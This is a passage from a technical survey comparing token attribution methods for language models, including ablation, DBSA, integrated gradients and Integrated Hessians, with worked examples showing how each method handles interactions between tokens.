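A small function reproduces the leave-one-out pattern. Let $q$ stand for the question and $c_1$ and $c_2$ for two passages that both contain the answer. If the model needs the question and at least one passage, its output is

$$F = q\,(c_1 + c_2 - c_1c_2)$$

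Removing the question lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the question scores 1. Removing either passage changes nothing, so each passage scores 0. From these scores, the model appears to depend on the question alone. The scores add up to the total change of 1, so the excess is zero, even though the function consists entirely of interactions. This happens because the question has an interaction of 1 with each passage, and the three-way interaction of −1 counts twice in the excess and cancels them.

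Sengupta and colleagues regard the question's high score as a failure, because removing the question disrupts the answer whatever the passages contain. The score correctly measures the effect of removing the question, but it does not help identify the passage that supplied the answer. To find that passage, an analyst can keep the question in every run and score only the passages, although redundant passages will still score close to zero.

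RISE-Lite's score for the question is harder to justify. A passage can support many questions, so the question normally provides information about the answer beyond what the passages provide.

The wider results do not clearly favour either method. Sengupta and colleagues measured how well the ranking of units survived changes to the prompt in a test on 20 examples. The average rank correlation was 0.81 for leave-one-out, 0.68 for attention and 0.31 for RISE. They also measured how far each method splits credit between duplicates, where lower is better. Leave-one-out did worst at 0.73, compared with 0.50 for RISE and 0.29 for attention. A separate breakdown by type of change gives RISE between 0.06 and 0.10 on the same measure, which is difficult to reconcile with 0.50.

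Another test, on 30 examples, compared removing the two highest-scoring units with removing the two lowest-scoring ones. When leave-one-out assigned the scores, removing the highest-scoring units lowered the answer's log-probability by an average of 3.79 more than removing the lowest-scoring ones. RISE had the same average and standard deviation. The two methods also had identical results for splitting credit between overlapping passages, so these tests give no evidence that RISE improves on leave-one-out.

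In theory, RISE misses duplicated information, just as ablation does. Sengupta and colleagues prove that two exact duplicates both score zero, since neither adds information once the other is present. They also state that adding a redundant unit leaves the original units' scores unchanged. These two results conflict if the added unit copies one that had a positive score.

They also suggest that repeating a safety instruction five times could give it roughly five times as much credit under methods such as ablation. But if one copy is sufficient, the theorem implies that every copy has a raw score of zero. Repetition can increase the total only if each copy still changes the output when the others are present.

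### Unnatural inputs

The theorem still holds when a removal leaves an unnatural text, but the model's response to the damaged text can produce an interaction. In the prompt about Palm Coast, suppose the output is 1 with the full name, 0.8 with both words blank and 0.5 with only one word blank, because half a name is misleading. Removing either word alone lowers the output by 0.5, so the two ablation scores add up to 1, but removing both words lowers it by only 0.2. The difference of 0.8 is a real interaction in the model's outputs, but it comes from the broken name and not from how the model uses the city.

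Removing both words together avoids the broken name. Another option is to average over many replacements. Deng and colleagues show that the resulting score averages the token's main effect and all its interactions over those replacements. If a token interacts positively with its neighbour under one replacement and equally negatively under another, the two cancel out in the average.

### Ablation when only text is available

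Rauba and colleagues call their sampling test for text-only access Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA). It changes one word at a time, but uses close substitutes instead of blanks. For each word, the procedure is as follows:

1. Obtain a few substitutes. Rauba and colleagues asked GPT-4 for synonyms, which worked better in their tests than word2vec, an older source of word embeddings. For "defendant" the substitutes were "accused", "respondent" and "litigant".
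2. Sample many answers to the original prompt and to each altered prompt. Their published code draws 40 answers per prompt by default.
3. Convert every answer into an embedding and calculate the energy distance between the two groups of answers.
4. Mix the two groups, divide them again at random and recalculate the distance. The code repeats this 500 times. The p-value is the share of random divisions that produce a distance at least as large as the original one.
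5. Average the distances and the p-values over all substitutes, and over all occurrences of the word.

If $Y$ is the set of answers to the original prompt and $Y'$ the set of answers to the altered one, the energy distance is

$$E = 2\,\bar d(Y, Y') - \bar d(Y, Y) - \bar d(Y', Y')$$

where $\bar d$ is the average distance between answers from the two sets. The first term measures how far the answers differ between prompts, and the other two subtract the variation within each prompt.

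The p-values need some caution because averaging several of them loses the usual guarantee that only 5 per cent of unimportant words will have a value below 0.05. Testing many words adds to the problem, since even valid p-values would produce about three false alarms at that threshold in a prompt of 60 unimportant words.

A word can also get a low DBSA score even when the model uses the information in it. If replacing "dyspnea" with "breathlessness" in a patient's notes doesn't change the answers, the model may still depend entirely on the symptom. DBSA uses synonyms to approximate very small changes, so it is closer to a plain gradient than to IG.

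DBSA can still underrate repeated words, because it changes each occurrence separately and leaves the others in place. A name that appears three times can score close to zero, just as in ordinary ablation. Averaging over the occurrences does not help, because each score is low.

The ablation theorem also applies to DBSA, at least when each word has one fixed substitute. We can define $F(z)$ as minus the energy distance between the answers to a prompt $z$ and the answers to the original prompt. $F$ is then zero for the original prompt, so a word's ablation score equals its DBSA score. Each DBSA score therefore combines a main effect with interactions, and because it is a distance, it does not show the direction in which the answers moved.

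Rauba and colleagues found that rankings of words by DBSA score had little in common across seven models, with rank correlations from −0.07 to 0.44 and only 0.14 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They interpret this as evidence that the models are sensitive to different words. Random variation could also explain it, since none of the five highest-scoring words in their clinical example had a significant effect, and rankings of very small effects are unreliable. The correlation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 settled as the number of samples grew, but a correlation can still be stable and low if most words have almost no effect.

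Rauba and colleagues leave the extension to several tokens for future work and list five difficulties:

- An analyst has to decide which units to test, such as groups of tokens, sentences or meanings.
- These units overlap and interact, so their effects are not independent.
- The estimates become noisier because the effects of different units vary together.
- Changing the text in several places can alter its meaning as a whole.
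- The results need a new form of display, because highlighting gives each word one colour and has no obvious way to show an effect that belongs to a pair.

Where token probabilities are available, the DBSA paper suggests dividing the variation in the output among tokens, phrases and larger parts of the prompt. The idea comes from analysis of variance, a statistical method that can estimate interactions separately from main effects. Estimating interactions this way would require prompts in which several parts change together, which DBSA does not currently produce.

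## What integrated gradients does with interactions

Integrated gradients (IG) gives each token a single score, the sum of its main effect and a share of every interaction it belongs to. The common view is that IG reveals joint effects because it moves all tokens together, but an analyst cannot tell from a token's score how much of it comes from interactions.

### How IG divides an interaction

Consider a single Taylor term $c\,d_1^{\,p}\,d_2^{\,q}$, where $d_1 = x_1 - x'_1$ and $d_2 = x_2 - x'_2$ are the distances of two tokens from the baseline. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the straight path, both distances have $\alpha$ times their full value. The slope with respect to the first token is therefore $c\,p\,(\alpha d_1)^{p-1}(\alpha d_2)^q$. IG multiplies this slope by $d_1$ and averages over the path:

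$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \int_0^1 c\,p\,d_1^{\,p}\,d_2^{\,q}\,\alpha^{p+q-1}\,d\alpha = \frac{p}{p+q}\; c\,d_1^{\,p}\,d_2^{\,q}$$

The first token receives $p/(p+q)$ of the term, and by the same calculation the second receives $q/(p+q)$. The IG score for a sum of functions is the sum of their IG scores, so we can treat every term of the Taylor expansion separately. This gives the theorem that Deng and colleagues prove for IG:

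$$\mathrm{IG}_i = J(\{i\}) + \sum_{S \ni i,\; |S| \ge 2}\;\; \sum_{\kappa \in \Omega_S} \frac{\kappa_i}{\sum_j \kappa_j}\, I(\kappa)$$

Here $\kappa$ is the list of exponents in one term, $I(\kappa)$ is the value of that term at the real input, and $\Omega_S$ contains the terms that involve exactly the tokens in $S$. Integrated gradients assigns a term with only one token entirely to that token, so it does not split main effects. If a token's embedding has many coordinates, the token's exponent is the sum of the exponents of those coordinates.

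The rule gives the same scores as the integral for the "not good" example. The interaction term, $-2.5ab$, has an exponent of 1 for each word, so each word receives half of the coefficient, −1.25. "Not" scores −0.5 − 1.25 = −1.75, and "good" scores 2 − 1.25 = 0.75.

Deng and colleagues also rebuilt the IG scores for digit-recognition networks from low-order terms, with an average error of 0.82 per cent. The earlier caveat about the baseline applies here too.

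The theorem requires a Taylor series, which ReLU networks do not have. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* partly addresses this by showing that IG scores for networks with ReLU and max functions coincide with the scores for smooth approximations of those networks. However, IG is not always defined. For example, $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has no derivative where its two inputs are equal, and they are equal all along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Software will still return scores, but they depend on how the programmer wrote the function. If the code computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$ and sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, the second input receives the whole score. A smooth approximation gives each input half. Exact ties should be rare in real embeddings.

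### Comparison with the Shapley value

The Shapley value splits each interaction equally among its members, regardless of the exponents. The function $x_1^2x_2$ rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 1). IG gives the first token 2/3 of this increase and the second 1/3, while the Shapley value gives each 1/2.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn argue that the equal split ignores how the function works. Their example is $x_1^{100}x_2$ at the input (2, 2), where the output is $2^{101}$. The Shapley value credits each input with half of this output, while IG credits the first input with 100/101 of it. The argument is good for inputs that can take intermediate values, such as the brightness of a pixel, because a small change in $x_1$ then changes the output far more than a small change in $x_2$. It is weaker for tokens, which are either present or absent. If 1 stands for a present token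 and 0 for an absent one, $x_1^{100}x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ have the same output for every possible text.

Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where the two methods differ even more. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3), the first input is smaller along the whole path, so IG gives it the full score of 1 and gives the other input 0. The Shapley value again gives each input 1/2, and ablation gives each 1, because the output falls to 0 when either input does. Although they introduced IG, they call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer IG's answer over the Shapley value's, or the reverse.

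The two methods agree when, within each term, all tokens have the same exponent, as in the study-room function, where every exponent is 1.

### Ablation and IG on the test functions

The table compares both methods on AND, OR and XOR, using the formulas given earlier. The last row adds a function without any interaction.

| Function | Total change | Ablation scores | IG scores | Interaction $J$ |
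|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: $x_1x_2$ | 1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | 1 |
| OR: $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$ | 1 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | −1 |
| XOR: $x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2$ | 0 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | −2 |
| Half-sum: $\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2$ | 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 0 |

The main advantage of IG over ablation is that it gives credit to redundant tokens, as in the OR case. It does so because it also measures slopes near the baseline, where neither token is fully present and each still raises the output. If any one of $k$ tokens is enough for the answer, and the function treats them all alike, each gets an IG score of $1/k$. In the legal prompt that names the defendant three times, each mention could score about a third of the name's total effect, instead of the zero it gets from ablation. With 100 copies, each would score only 0.01 and could look unimportant, so an analyst should add up the scores of repeated mentions.

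This advantage comes from measuring a token's effect when other tokens are missing, which does not require gradients. The Shapley value does this using only ordinary outputs for texts with some tokens removed, and it also gives each of the $k$ tokens $1/k$.

IG gives AND and OR identical scores, even though their interactions have opposite signs. The analyst therefore cannot tell from the scores alone whether both tokens are necessary or either one is sufficient. This matters when the aim is to remove a piece of information from a prompt, because deleting one token is enough if both are necessary, but not if either is sufficient. The half-sum, in which the tokens don't interact, also gets the same scores, so equal positive scores are not evidence of an interaction.

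For XOR, IG gives both tokens a score of zero, as it would for a function that ignores its input, because each token's main effect of 1 cancels its share of the interaction, which is −1. In the model that scores how critical a review is, "not" and "bad" would both seem irrelevant in "not bad". Ablation is more informative here, because it shows that removing either token raises the score by 1. Completeness does not prevent this failure, since the total change is zero and the two zero scores add up to it.

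### Two functions with the same scores

Since AND and OR differ in their ablation scores, an analyst can identify interactions by running both methods when there are two tokens and the function is like those in the table. Ablation gives each token the whole interaction and IG gives it half, so a token's ablation score minus its IG score is $J/2$.

With three tokens it no longer works. Consider these two functions:

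$$f = 2(x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3)$$

$$g = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + 3x_1x_2x_3$$

In $f$, every pair of tokens adds 2 and no token has an effect alone. In $g$, each token adds 1 by itself, no two tokens interact, and all three together add another 3. Both functions output 6 when all tokens are present and 0 when none are.

| | $f$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output with one token | 0 | 1 |
| Output with two tokens | 2 | 2 |
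| Output with three tokens | 6 | 6 |
| Ablation score of each token | 4 | 4 |
| IG score of each token | 2 | 2 |

Removing any one token leaves an output of 2, so every ablation score is 6 − 2 = 4. For IG, each token in $f$ belongs to two pairs and receives half of each pair's interaction, which gives 1 + 1 = 2. In $g$, it receives its main effect of 1 and a third of the three-way interaction, which also gives 2. The excess from the previous section is 12 − 6 = 6 in both cases, so the check shows that some tokens interact but not which ones.

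An analyst with both lists of scores could not tell whether the model combines tokens in pairs or needs all three. Black-box access is enough to find out, because the output is 0 for $f$ and 1 for $g$ when only one token is present.

Both methods fail because three tokens can have seven effects (three main effects, three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction), and each method reports at most three numbers. Measuring interactions with gradients requires a method that scores pairs of tokens, such as Integrated Hessians, which uses second derivatives.

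### Points between tokens

IG does use information that no removal experiment can supply, because it evaluates the model at embeddings between the baseline and the real tokens. To see the effect, we can add a term to AND that is zero for every possible text:

$$h = x_1x_2 + 3x_1(1-x_1)x_2$$

The second term contains both $x_1$ and $1-x_1$, one of which is zero whenever the first token is fully present or fully absent. So $h$ has the same output as AND for all four combinations of present and absent tokens, and the two functions differ only at intermediate values. At (½, ½), AND outputs 0.25 and $h$ outputs 0.625.

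The function $h$ has the same main effects, interactions and ablation scores as AND, but different IG scores. Along the path, where $x_1 = x_2 = \alpha$, the slope of $h$ is $4\alpha - 6\alpha^2$ for the first token and $4\alpha - 3\alpha^2$ for the second. These slopes average to 0 and 1, so the IG scores are (0, 1) instead of the (½, ½) for AND. The first token seems to contribute nothing, even though the output is zero without it.

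Replacing the 3 with another number $c$ gives scores of $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{c}{6}$ and $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{c}{6}$. With $c = -3$ the scores are $(1, 0)$, and with $c = 6$ they are $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac32)$. Changing $c$ can produce any two scores that add up to 1, without changing the output for any text.

This also limits implementation invariance, one of the properties that Sundararajan and colleagues require of an attribution method. A method with this property gives the same scores to any two networks that have the same output for every input. IG has this property if "every input" includes all possible embeddings. But it can still give different scores to two language models that agree on every text, as it does for AND and $h$.

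The difference between AND and $h$ can be information about the model or an artefact, depending on what the analyst wants to know. The extra term is part of the function the network computes. It would matter to someone who feeds the network soft prompts, which are embeddings found by optimisation that need not match any token. It could also matter to a researcher who studies how the network computes its output.

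For someone who wants to know how the words of a prompt affected an answer, the difference is an artefact. A user can enter only whole tokens, so no edit of the prompt could confirm or refute the claim that the first token in $h$ contributes nothing and the second contributes everything. Training on text also gives the model no direct reason to behave in any particular way between tokens.

Ablation and the Shapley value also use unfamiliar inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the Shapley value runs the model on mixtures of the input and the baseline that may be very different from anything in its training data. The objection is fair, but if the baseline is a token, an analyst can at least write out these mixtures, run them and look at the model's answers.

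### Sequential Integrated Gradients

Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, raises a related objection to the straight path. When all words move at once, the points along the way can amount to sentences with no clear meaning, or with a very different meaning from the original. The proposed method, SIG, moves one word at a time and keeps the others fixed. If $\bar{x}^i$ is the text with word $i$ replaced by the mask token, and $m$ is the mask token's embedding, the score before normalisation is

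$$\mathrm{SIG}_i = (x_i - m)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} F\big(\bar{x}^i + \alpha(x - \bar{x}^i)\big)\,d\alpha = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^i)$$

Enguehard presents the second equality as a form of completeness for each word, but its right-hand side is the single-token ablation score with the mask token as the replacement. Only one word changes along the path, so the whole change in output is attributed to that word, and the intermediate points don't affect its total. In the example above, SIG gives $h$ and AND the same scores, (1, 1). The last step of SIG divides all scores by their overall size, which doesn't change their ranking.

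SIG therefore removes the problem of the points between tokens by giving up what distinguishes IG from ablation, the splitting of interactions between words. Each word receives in full every interaction it takes part in, and for OR both words score zero. SIG can still divide a word's score among the coordinates of its embedding, which ablating the whole word cannot do, but few users of token scores need that.

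Enguehard compared SIG with IG and four other gradient methods on three models related to BERT, an early transformer, and three collections of film reviews. The tests masked the 20 per cent of words with the highest or lowest scores and measured how the prediction changed. SIG did better than IG in 23 of 27 comparisons. Enguehard concludes that intermediate sentences should stay close in meaning to the original.

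The equality suggests another explanation, which is that SIG has an advantage over a method that spreads each interaction among the words involved, because both SIG and the tests measure the effect of masking words. The comparison did not include ablation, which should rank words almost identically and takes far less computation. For a sentence of 25 words, about the average in one of the collections, SIG with 10 steps takes 250 forward and 250 backward passes, while ablation takes 26 forward passes. With 50 steps, SIG took two days to score 2,000 longer reviews for one model and about five days for each of the other two.

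The same paper also tested a method that still changes all the words together but passes through the embeddings of real words instead of points on a straight line. With the mask token as the baseline, this method did worse than ordinary IG in most comparisons. Enguehard takes this as evidence that the gaps between token embeddings matter less than one might think. But IG itself improved considerably when the mask token replaced padding as the baseline, so its scores depended on at least one end of the path.

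### The case for the straight path

Apollo Research's blog post *Interpretability* defends IG for a different purpose, measuring how strongly a feature in one layer of a network affects a feature in the next layer. The post calls this effect an interaction, but $J$ describes how two causes combine. Even if IG measures these effects well, that would not show that it reveals interactions between tokens.

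The argument begins with four requirements for attribution scores. Networks that compute the same function should get the same scores, the scores should be complete, an input that the function ignores should score zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of functions should be the weighted sum of their scores. According to the post, only path methods meet all four. These methods add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, or average the results over several paths.

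The choice of route can change the scores completely. For AND, moving the first token all the way and then the second gives scores of (0, 1), because the first token has no effect while the second is missing. The reverse order gives (1, 0). The Shapley value averages the scores over all such orders, while IG moves the tokens together along the diagonal.

Apollo Research adds a fifth requirement to select one path. The activations of a hidden layer form a vector, and the axes used to describe it are largely arbitrary, so we can rotate them until the vector lies along a single axis. That axis should receive the whole score and the others nothing, since the activations have no component along those other axes. Only the straight path meets this requirement for every function, because any other path moves along them too.

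The argument that the four requirements leave only path methods has a gap. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* cites counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims and repairs the result by also requiring that no input has a negative score if the output never falls as inputs move from the baseline towards their real values. With this addition, the only remaining methods are averages over paths on which no input moves backwards, and the rest of Apollo Research's argument can proceed.

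The rotation argument is persuasive for hidden layers. The effect of setting one coordinate of an activation vector to zero depends on the choice of axes, and the network may receive activations unlike any it normally produces. Tokens are different because the text already divides the input into positions. A rotation that mixed the embeddings of "not" and "good" would produce coordinates that belong to neither word. A rotation within one token's embedding keeps the words separate, but it doesn't affect token ablation, which replaces the whole embedding. The fifth requirement is therefore a reason to prefer IG to ablating single coordinates, but not to ablating tokens.

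The post makes modest claims about IG, calling it "a decent attribution method" and reporting no principled way to choose a baseline. In the comments, one reader doubts that completeness is desirable and argues that no sensible method can achieve it. The reply is that scores without some constraint of this kind would hardly count as attributions.

### An impossibility theorem for complete methods

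*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete and linear methods can do no better than random guessing at answering some questions about a model. IG is one of these methods, and so is SHAP, a widely used method based on the Shapley value.

The questions concern how the output responds when one feature changes slightly. Suppose a user wants to know whether the model follows pattern $g_0$ or pattern $g_1$ within a distance $\delta$ of the feature's current value. For example, the output might rise with the feature under $g_0$ and fall under $g_1$. The user decides from the attribution scores alone. The theorem has four conditions:

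- The method is complete for every model, and it is linear in the following sense: if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score depends only on its own function.
- The feature is continuous, and its possible values extend beyond the distance $\delta$ in both directions.
- The baseline has a positive probability of lying outside that distance. If the baseline is a single input, as in IG, it must lie outside.
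- The class of possible models is rich enough. It must contain every function that follows the pattern within the distance $\delta$ and consists of two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Under these conditions, any rule for deciding between the patterns satisfies

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Specificity is the probability of correctly choosing $g_0$, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly choosing $g_1$, each measured on the model where the rule does worst. For a coin flip, specificity and sensitivity sum to 1.

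A pair of models with a single input $u$ shows why. The baseline is $u = 0$ and the real input is $u = 1$. Model A outputs $u$. Model B's output rises with a slope of 2 until it reaches 1.5 at $u = 0.75$, then falls with a slope of −2. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the real input, so by completeness $u$ gets a score of 1 in both. Yet a small increase in $u$ from 1 raises A's output and lowers B's. In general, we can keep a model's behaviour near the input the same and change the function elsewhere to give the score any value.

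The theorem concerns using a score that depends on a distant baseline to predict the effect of a small change. It does not involve interactions, because these models have only one input. The theorem does not apply to plain gradients, which are not complete and do not depend on a baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a small enough neighbourhood, a test based on gradients can always determine whether the output is sensitive to the feature.

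The theorem is also about the worst case, and a trained network may behave better than the worst member of its class. To go beyond the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues consider the simple models $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, and give conditions under which the score has the wrong sign for between 25 and 50 per cent of models. They also trained neural networks on eight datasets of tables and images and varied one feature by up to 10 per cent of its range. SHAP and IG were close to random guessing at predicting whether increasing the feature would raise the output, and at identifying the features that the output was most sensitive to. On simple tables, plain gradients and two other local methods could do better, but on images every method was close to chance. The experiments did not include language models.

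The theorem does not cover single-token ablation, because ablation is not complete, but that does not make ablation better at answering the theorem's questions. When a model has only one input, ablation and IG both give the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Models A and B therefore both get an ablation score of 1, so ablation cannot distinguish them either.

Ablation has an advantage if the question is what happens when the baseline replaces a token. For smaller changes, such as replacing "dyspnea" with "breathlessness", neither ablation nor integrated gradients reliably predicts the effect if the scores were computed from a padding baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on the changes of interest. For a change of wording, this testing requires only black-box access.

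## Measuring interactions with second derivatives

Some gradient methods score pairs or groups of tokens instead of single tokens. Most of them use second derivatives, which measure how the slope for one token changes as another token varies. One of them, Integrated Hessians, can distinguish AND from OR, which IG cannot. But it assigns only part of a pairwise interaction to the pair, and it spreads a three-token interaction over pairs that do not interact.

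### Mixed second derivatives

If a model adds the separate effects of two tokens, then $F = g(x_1) + h(x_2)$. The slope of $F$ with respect to $x_1$ does not depend on $x_2$, so the mixed second derivative $\partial^2 F/\partial x_1 \partial x_2$ is zero everywhere. A nonzero value at any point shows that the model does more than add the two effects.

For AND, OR and XOR, the mixed derivative is 1, −1 and −2 at every point, the same as the interaction $J$. For other smooth functions of two inputs it varies from point to point, and $J$ is its total over the rectangle between the baseline and the input:

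$$J(\{1,2\}) = \int_{x'_1}^{x_1}\int_{x'_2}^{x_2} \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial u\,\partial v}(u,v)\,dv\,du$$

The four-run formula for $J$ gives the same total without any derivatives.

The second derivative at a single point can miss an interaction. Janizek and colleagues consider a neural network that computes XOR and whose output is flat near all four combinations of its inputs. The output curves only between these points, so the second derivatives are zero at each of them. A method that uses the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives, only at the real input would find no interaction. The mixed derivative for two tokens can also be zero because a third token is missing. For $x_1x_2x_3$, the mixed derivative for tokens 1 and 2 is $x_3$, which is 1 at the full input but 0 at the baseline.

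### Integrated Hessians

Integrated Hessians avoids this problem in the same way as IG, by collecting derivatives along a path. Janizek and colleagues derive it by applying IG to itself. The IG score of token $i$ depends on the input, so we can treat it as a function of the input $z$. If each token has a single coordinate, this function is

$$\phi_i(z) = (z_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(z - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

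We now ask how much of $\phi_i$ is due to token $j$, and answer with IG again. Differentiating $\phi_i$ with respect to $z_j$ produces a second derivative of $F$ and, by the chain rule, a factor of $\alpha$. At a fraction $\beta$ of the way along the path, $z_i - x'_i$ is $\beta$ times its full value, which adds a factor of $\beta$. For two different tokens, the result is

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

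For smooth functions $\Gamma_{ij}$ equals $\Gamma_{ji}$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add the two to get one score per pair, and the values below follow their convention. Janizek and colleagues list them separately, so their entries are half as large. The main-effect score of a token is what remains of its IG score:

$$\Gamma_{ii} = \phi_i - \sum_{j \neq i}\Gamma_{ij}$$

The main-effect scores and pair scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, so the method is complete.

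Since $\alpha$ and $\beta$ appear only as a product, we can write $s = \alpha\beta$ and reduce the double integral to a single one:

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 (-s\ln s)\,\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\big(x' + s(x - x')\big)\,ds$$

The weight $-s\ln s$ is zero at both ends of the path and highest at $s = 1/e$, about 37 per cent of the way from the baseline to the input. Integrated Hessians therefore gives the most weight to the curvature at points that match no text, and none to the curvature at the input.

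A real token has hundreds of coordinates. To score the interaction between two tokens, we add up $\Gamma$ over all pairs of coordinates with one from each token. Pairs within a single token count towards that token's main-effect score.

### Values for the test functions

IG gives a token the share $\kappa_i/K$ of a Taylor term, where $\kappa_i$ is the token's exponent and $K$ is the sum of all exponents in the term. Applying IG twice multiplies two such shares, so a pair of tokens receives $2\kappa_i\kappa_j/K^2$ of the term, and a single token receives $\kappa_i^2/K^2$ as its main effect.

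| Function | Interaction $J$ | Pair score | True main effects | Main-effect scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | ½ | 0, 0 | ¼, ¼ |
| OR | −1 | −½ | 1, 1 | ¾, ¾ |
| XOR | −2 | −1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |
| Half-sum | 0 | 0 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

IG gives AND, OR and the half-sum identical scores, but Integrated Hessians gives each a different pair score. For XOR, where IG gives both tokens zero, the pair score is negative. However, each pair score is only half of $J$, because the other half goes into the main effects. In AND, each token therefore seems to contribute ¼ by itself, although neither has any effect alone.

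The pair's share can also be much smaller than half. For $x_1^{100}x_2$, which matches AND on every text, the pair scores 200/101², or about 0.02, and the first token's main effect scores 0.98.

With three tokens, the method can also report pairwise interactions that do not exist. The function $x_1x_2x_3$ has only a three-way interaction, of size 1, but the method gives each pair a score of 2/9 and each token 1/9. If a model treated "kicked the bucket" this way, "kicked" and "the" would appear to interact without "bucket", even though the effect requires all three tokens.

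The method does distinguish the two functions that neither ablation nor IG could tell apart, $f = 2(x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3)$ and $g = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + 3x_1x_2x_3$:

| | $f$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| True interaction of each pair | 2 | 0 |
| Pair score | 1 | ⅔ |
| True main effect of each token | 0 | 1 |
| Main-effect score | 1 | 1⅓ |

The scores for $g$ would still mislead an analyst, because it has no pairwise interactions. Another function has exactly the same scores as $g$:

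$$\tfrac23(x_1 + x_2 + x_3) + \tfrac43(x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3)$$

This function combines tokens only in pairs, while $g$ combines them only in threes. A single run with one token present would distinguish the two functions, since this one outputs ⅔ and $g$ outputs 1.

### Tests on text and simulated data

Janizek and colleagues compared how DistilBERT and a simpler convolutional network, trained from scratch, handled "this movie was not bad". The convolutional network classified the sentence as negative with 97.6 per cent confidence, and most of its interactions were negative, including the one between "movie" and "bad". The comparison suggests that this network had not learned how negation works, which word scores alone would not show as clearly. But a pair score may include shares of larger interactions, so DistilBERT's positive score for "not" and "bad" could partly come from an interaction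 within a longer phrase.

Janizek and colleagues also tested Integrated Hessians on simulated data with ten inputs, where the correct output was a sum of 20 pairwise interactions. They removed the interactions that each method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured how fast its error grew. They write that Integrated Hessians beat every other method, although in a figure caption they make an exception for an approximate Shapley interaction index, which takes far longer to compute. Because the simulated interactions were all pairwise, the test could not show how the method handles interactions among three or more inputs.

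### The cost of second derivatives

Writing out the full Hessian is impractical for text. With 100 tokens and 768 coordinates per token, it has 5.9 billion entries at every point on the path. Software can instead multiply the Hessian by a chosen vector without constructing the full matrix. If the vector is one token's displacement from the baseline, a single product gives that token's interaction with every other token at that point on the path. Each product takes a few times as long as a forward pass.

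For 100 tokens and 50 points, the second-derivative method needs 5,000 of these products. Measuring $J$ directly for every pair takes 5,051 forward passes: one for the baseline, 100 for single tokens and 4,950 for pairs. The direct method takes less compute at this length, because each product takes more than a forward pass, and it needs only black-box access. For 1,000 tokens, the second-derivative method needs 50,000 products and the direct method about 500,000 forward passes, so second derivatives may take less compute.

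Janizek and colleagues observed the same pattern in timings on a small five-layer network. Integrated Hessians was slower than the alternatives with few inputs, but it scaled better as the number of inputs grew to 500. They estimated that the sampled Shapley interaction index would have taken 1,000 hours with 500 inputs.

### Sum of Powers

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn object that a pure interaction should count only for the set of tokens that produces it. Integrated Hessians violates this principle for AND, where it gives a quarter of the interaction to each token individually.

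They also extend the method to sets of up to $k$ tokens by applying IG $k$ times. It can then score triples, but the same problem remains. For $x_1x_2x_3$ with $k = 3$, the only real interaction is the triple, but it receives 2/9, the same as each of the three pairs. Each token receives 1/27.

Their alternative, Sum of Powers, assigns each interaction of up to $k$ tokens entirely to the set of tokens that produces it. It divides a larger interaction among its subsets of $k$ tokens, in proportion to the sum of the exponents in each subset. With $k = 2$, it assigns 3/8 of the term $x_1^2x_2x_3$ to each pair that includes the first token and 1/4 to the remaining pair.

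For AND, the pair correctly scores 1 and the tokens score 0. The scores for $f$ are also exact, at 2 for each pair and 0 for each token. For $g$, each token correctly scores 1, but each pair also scores 1 because the three-way interaction of 3 is divided among the pairs. Any complete method that reports only tokens and pairs has to include three-way interactions in those scores.

If no interaction involves more than two tokens, the pair score is $J$, so gradients affect only how larger interactions are divided. Calculating the scores directly from this definition would require separating interactions of every size, and the number of interactions doubles with each added token.

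### ReLU networks and SmoothHess

Networks built only from linear layers and ReLU compute functions made of flat pieces joined at sharp edges. The second derivatives of these functions are zero on every piece and undefined at the edges, so a program that computes them finds no interactions. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ matches AND on all four combinations of 0 and 1, but its mixed derivative is zero everywhere except on the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$.

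Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU in the trained network with SoftPlus, a smooth approximation with adjustable smoothing. The network needs no retraining. In this example, as the smoothing decreases, the pair score approaches $\tfrac12\ln 2$, or about 0.35. Applying IG to IG exactly, without the second-derivative formula, gives the same value. The polynomial version of AND gives ½ instead because Integrated Hessians, like IG, depends on how the function behaves between tokens.

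Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023) object in *SmoothHess* that SoftPlus smooths every neuron separately, which gives the user little control over the overall result. They tested a network trained on a toy function whose mixed derivative is 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the four quadrants around a point. The average of these four values is 2.5. As they varied the amount of smoothing, the SoftPlus estimate reached this average only over a narrow range.

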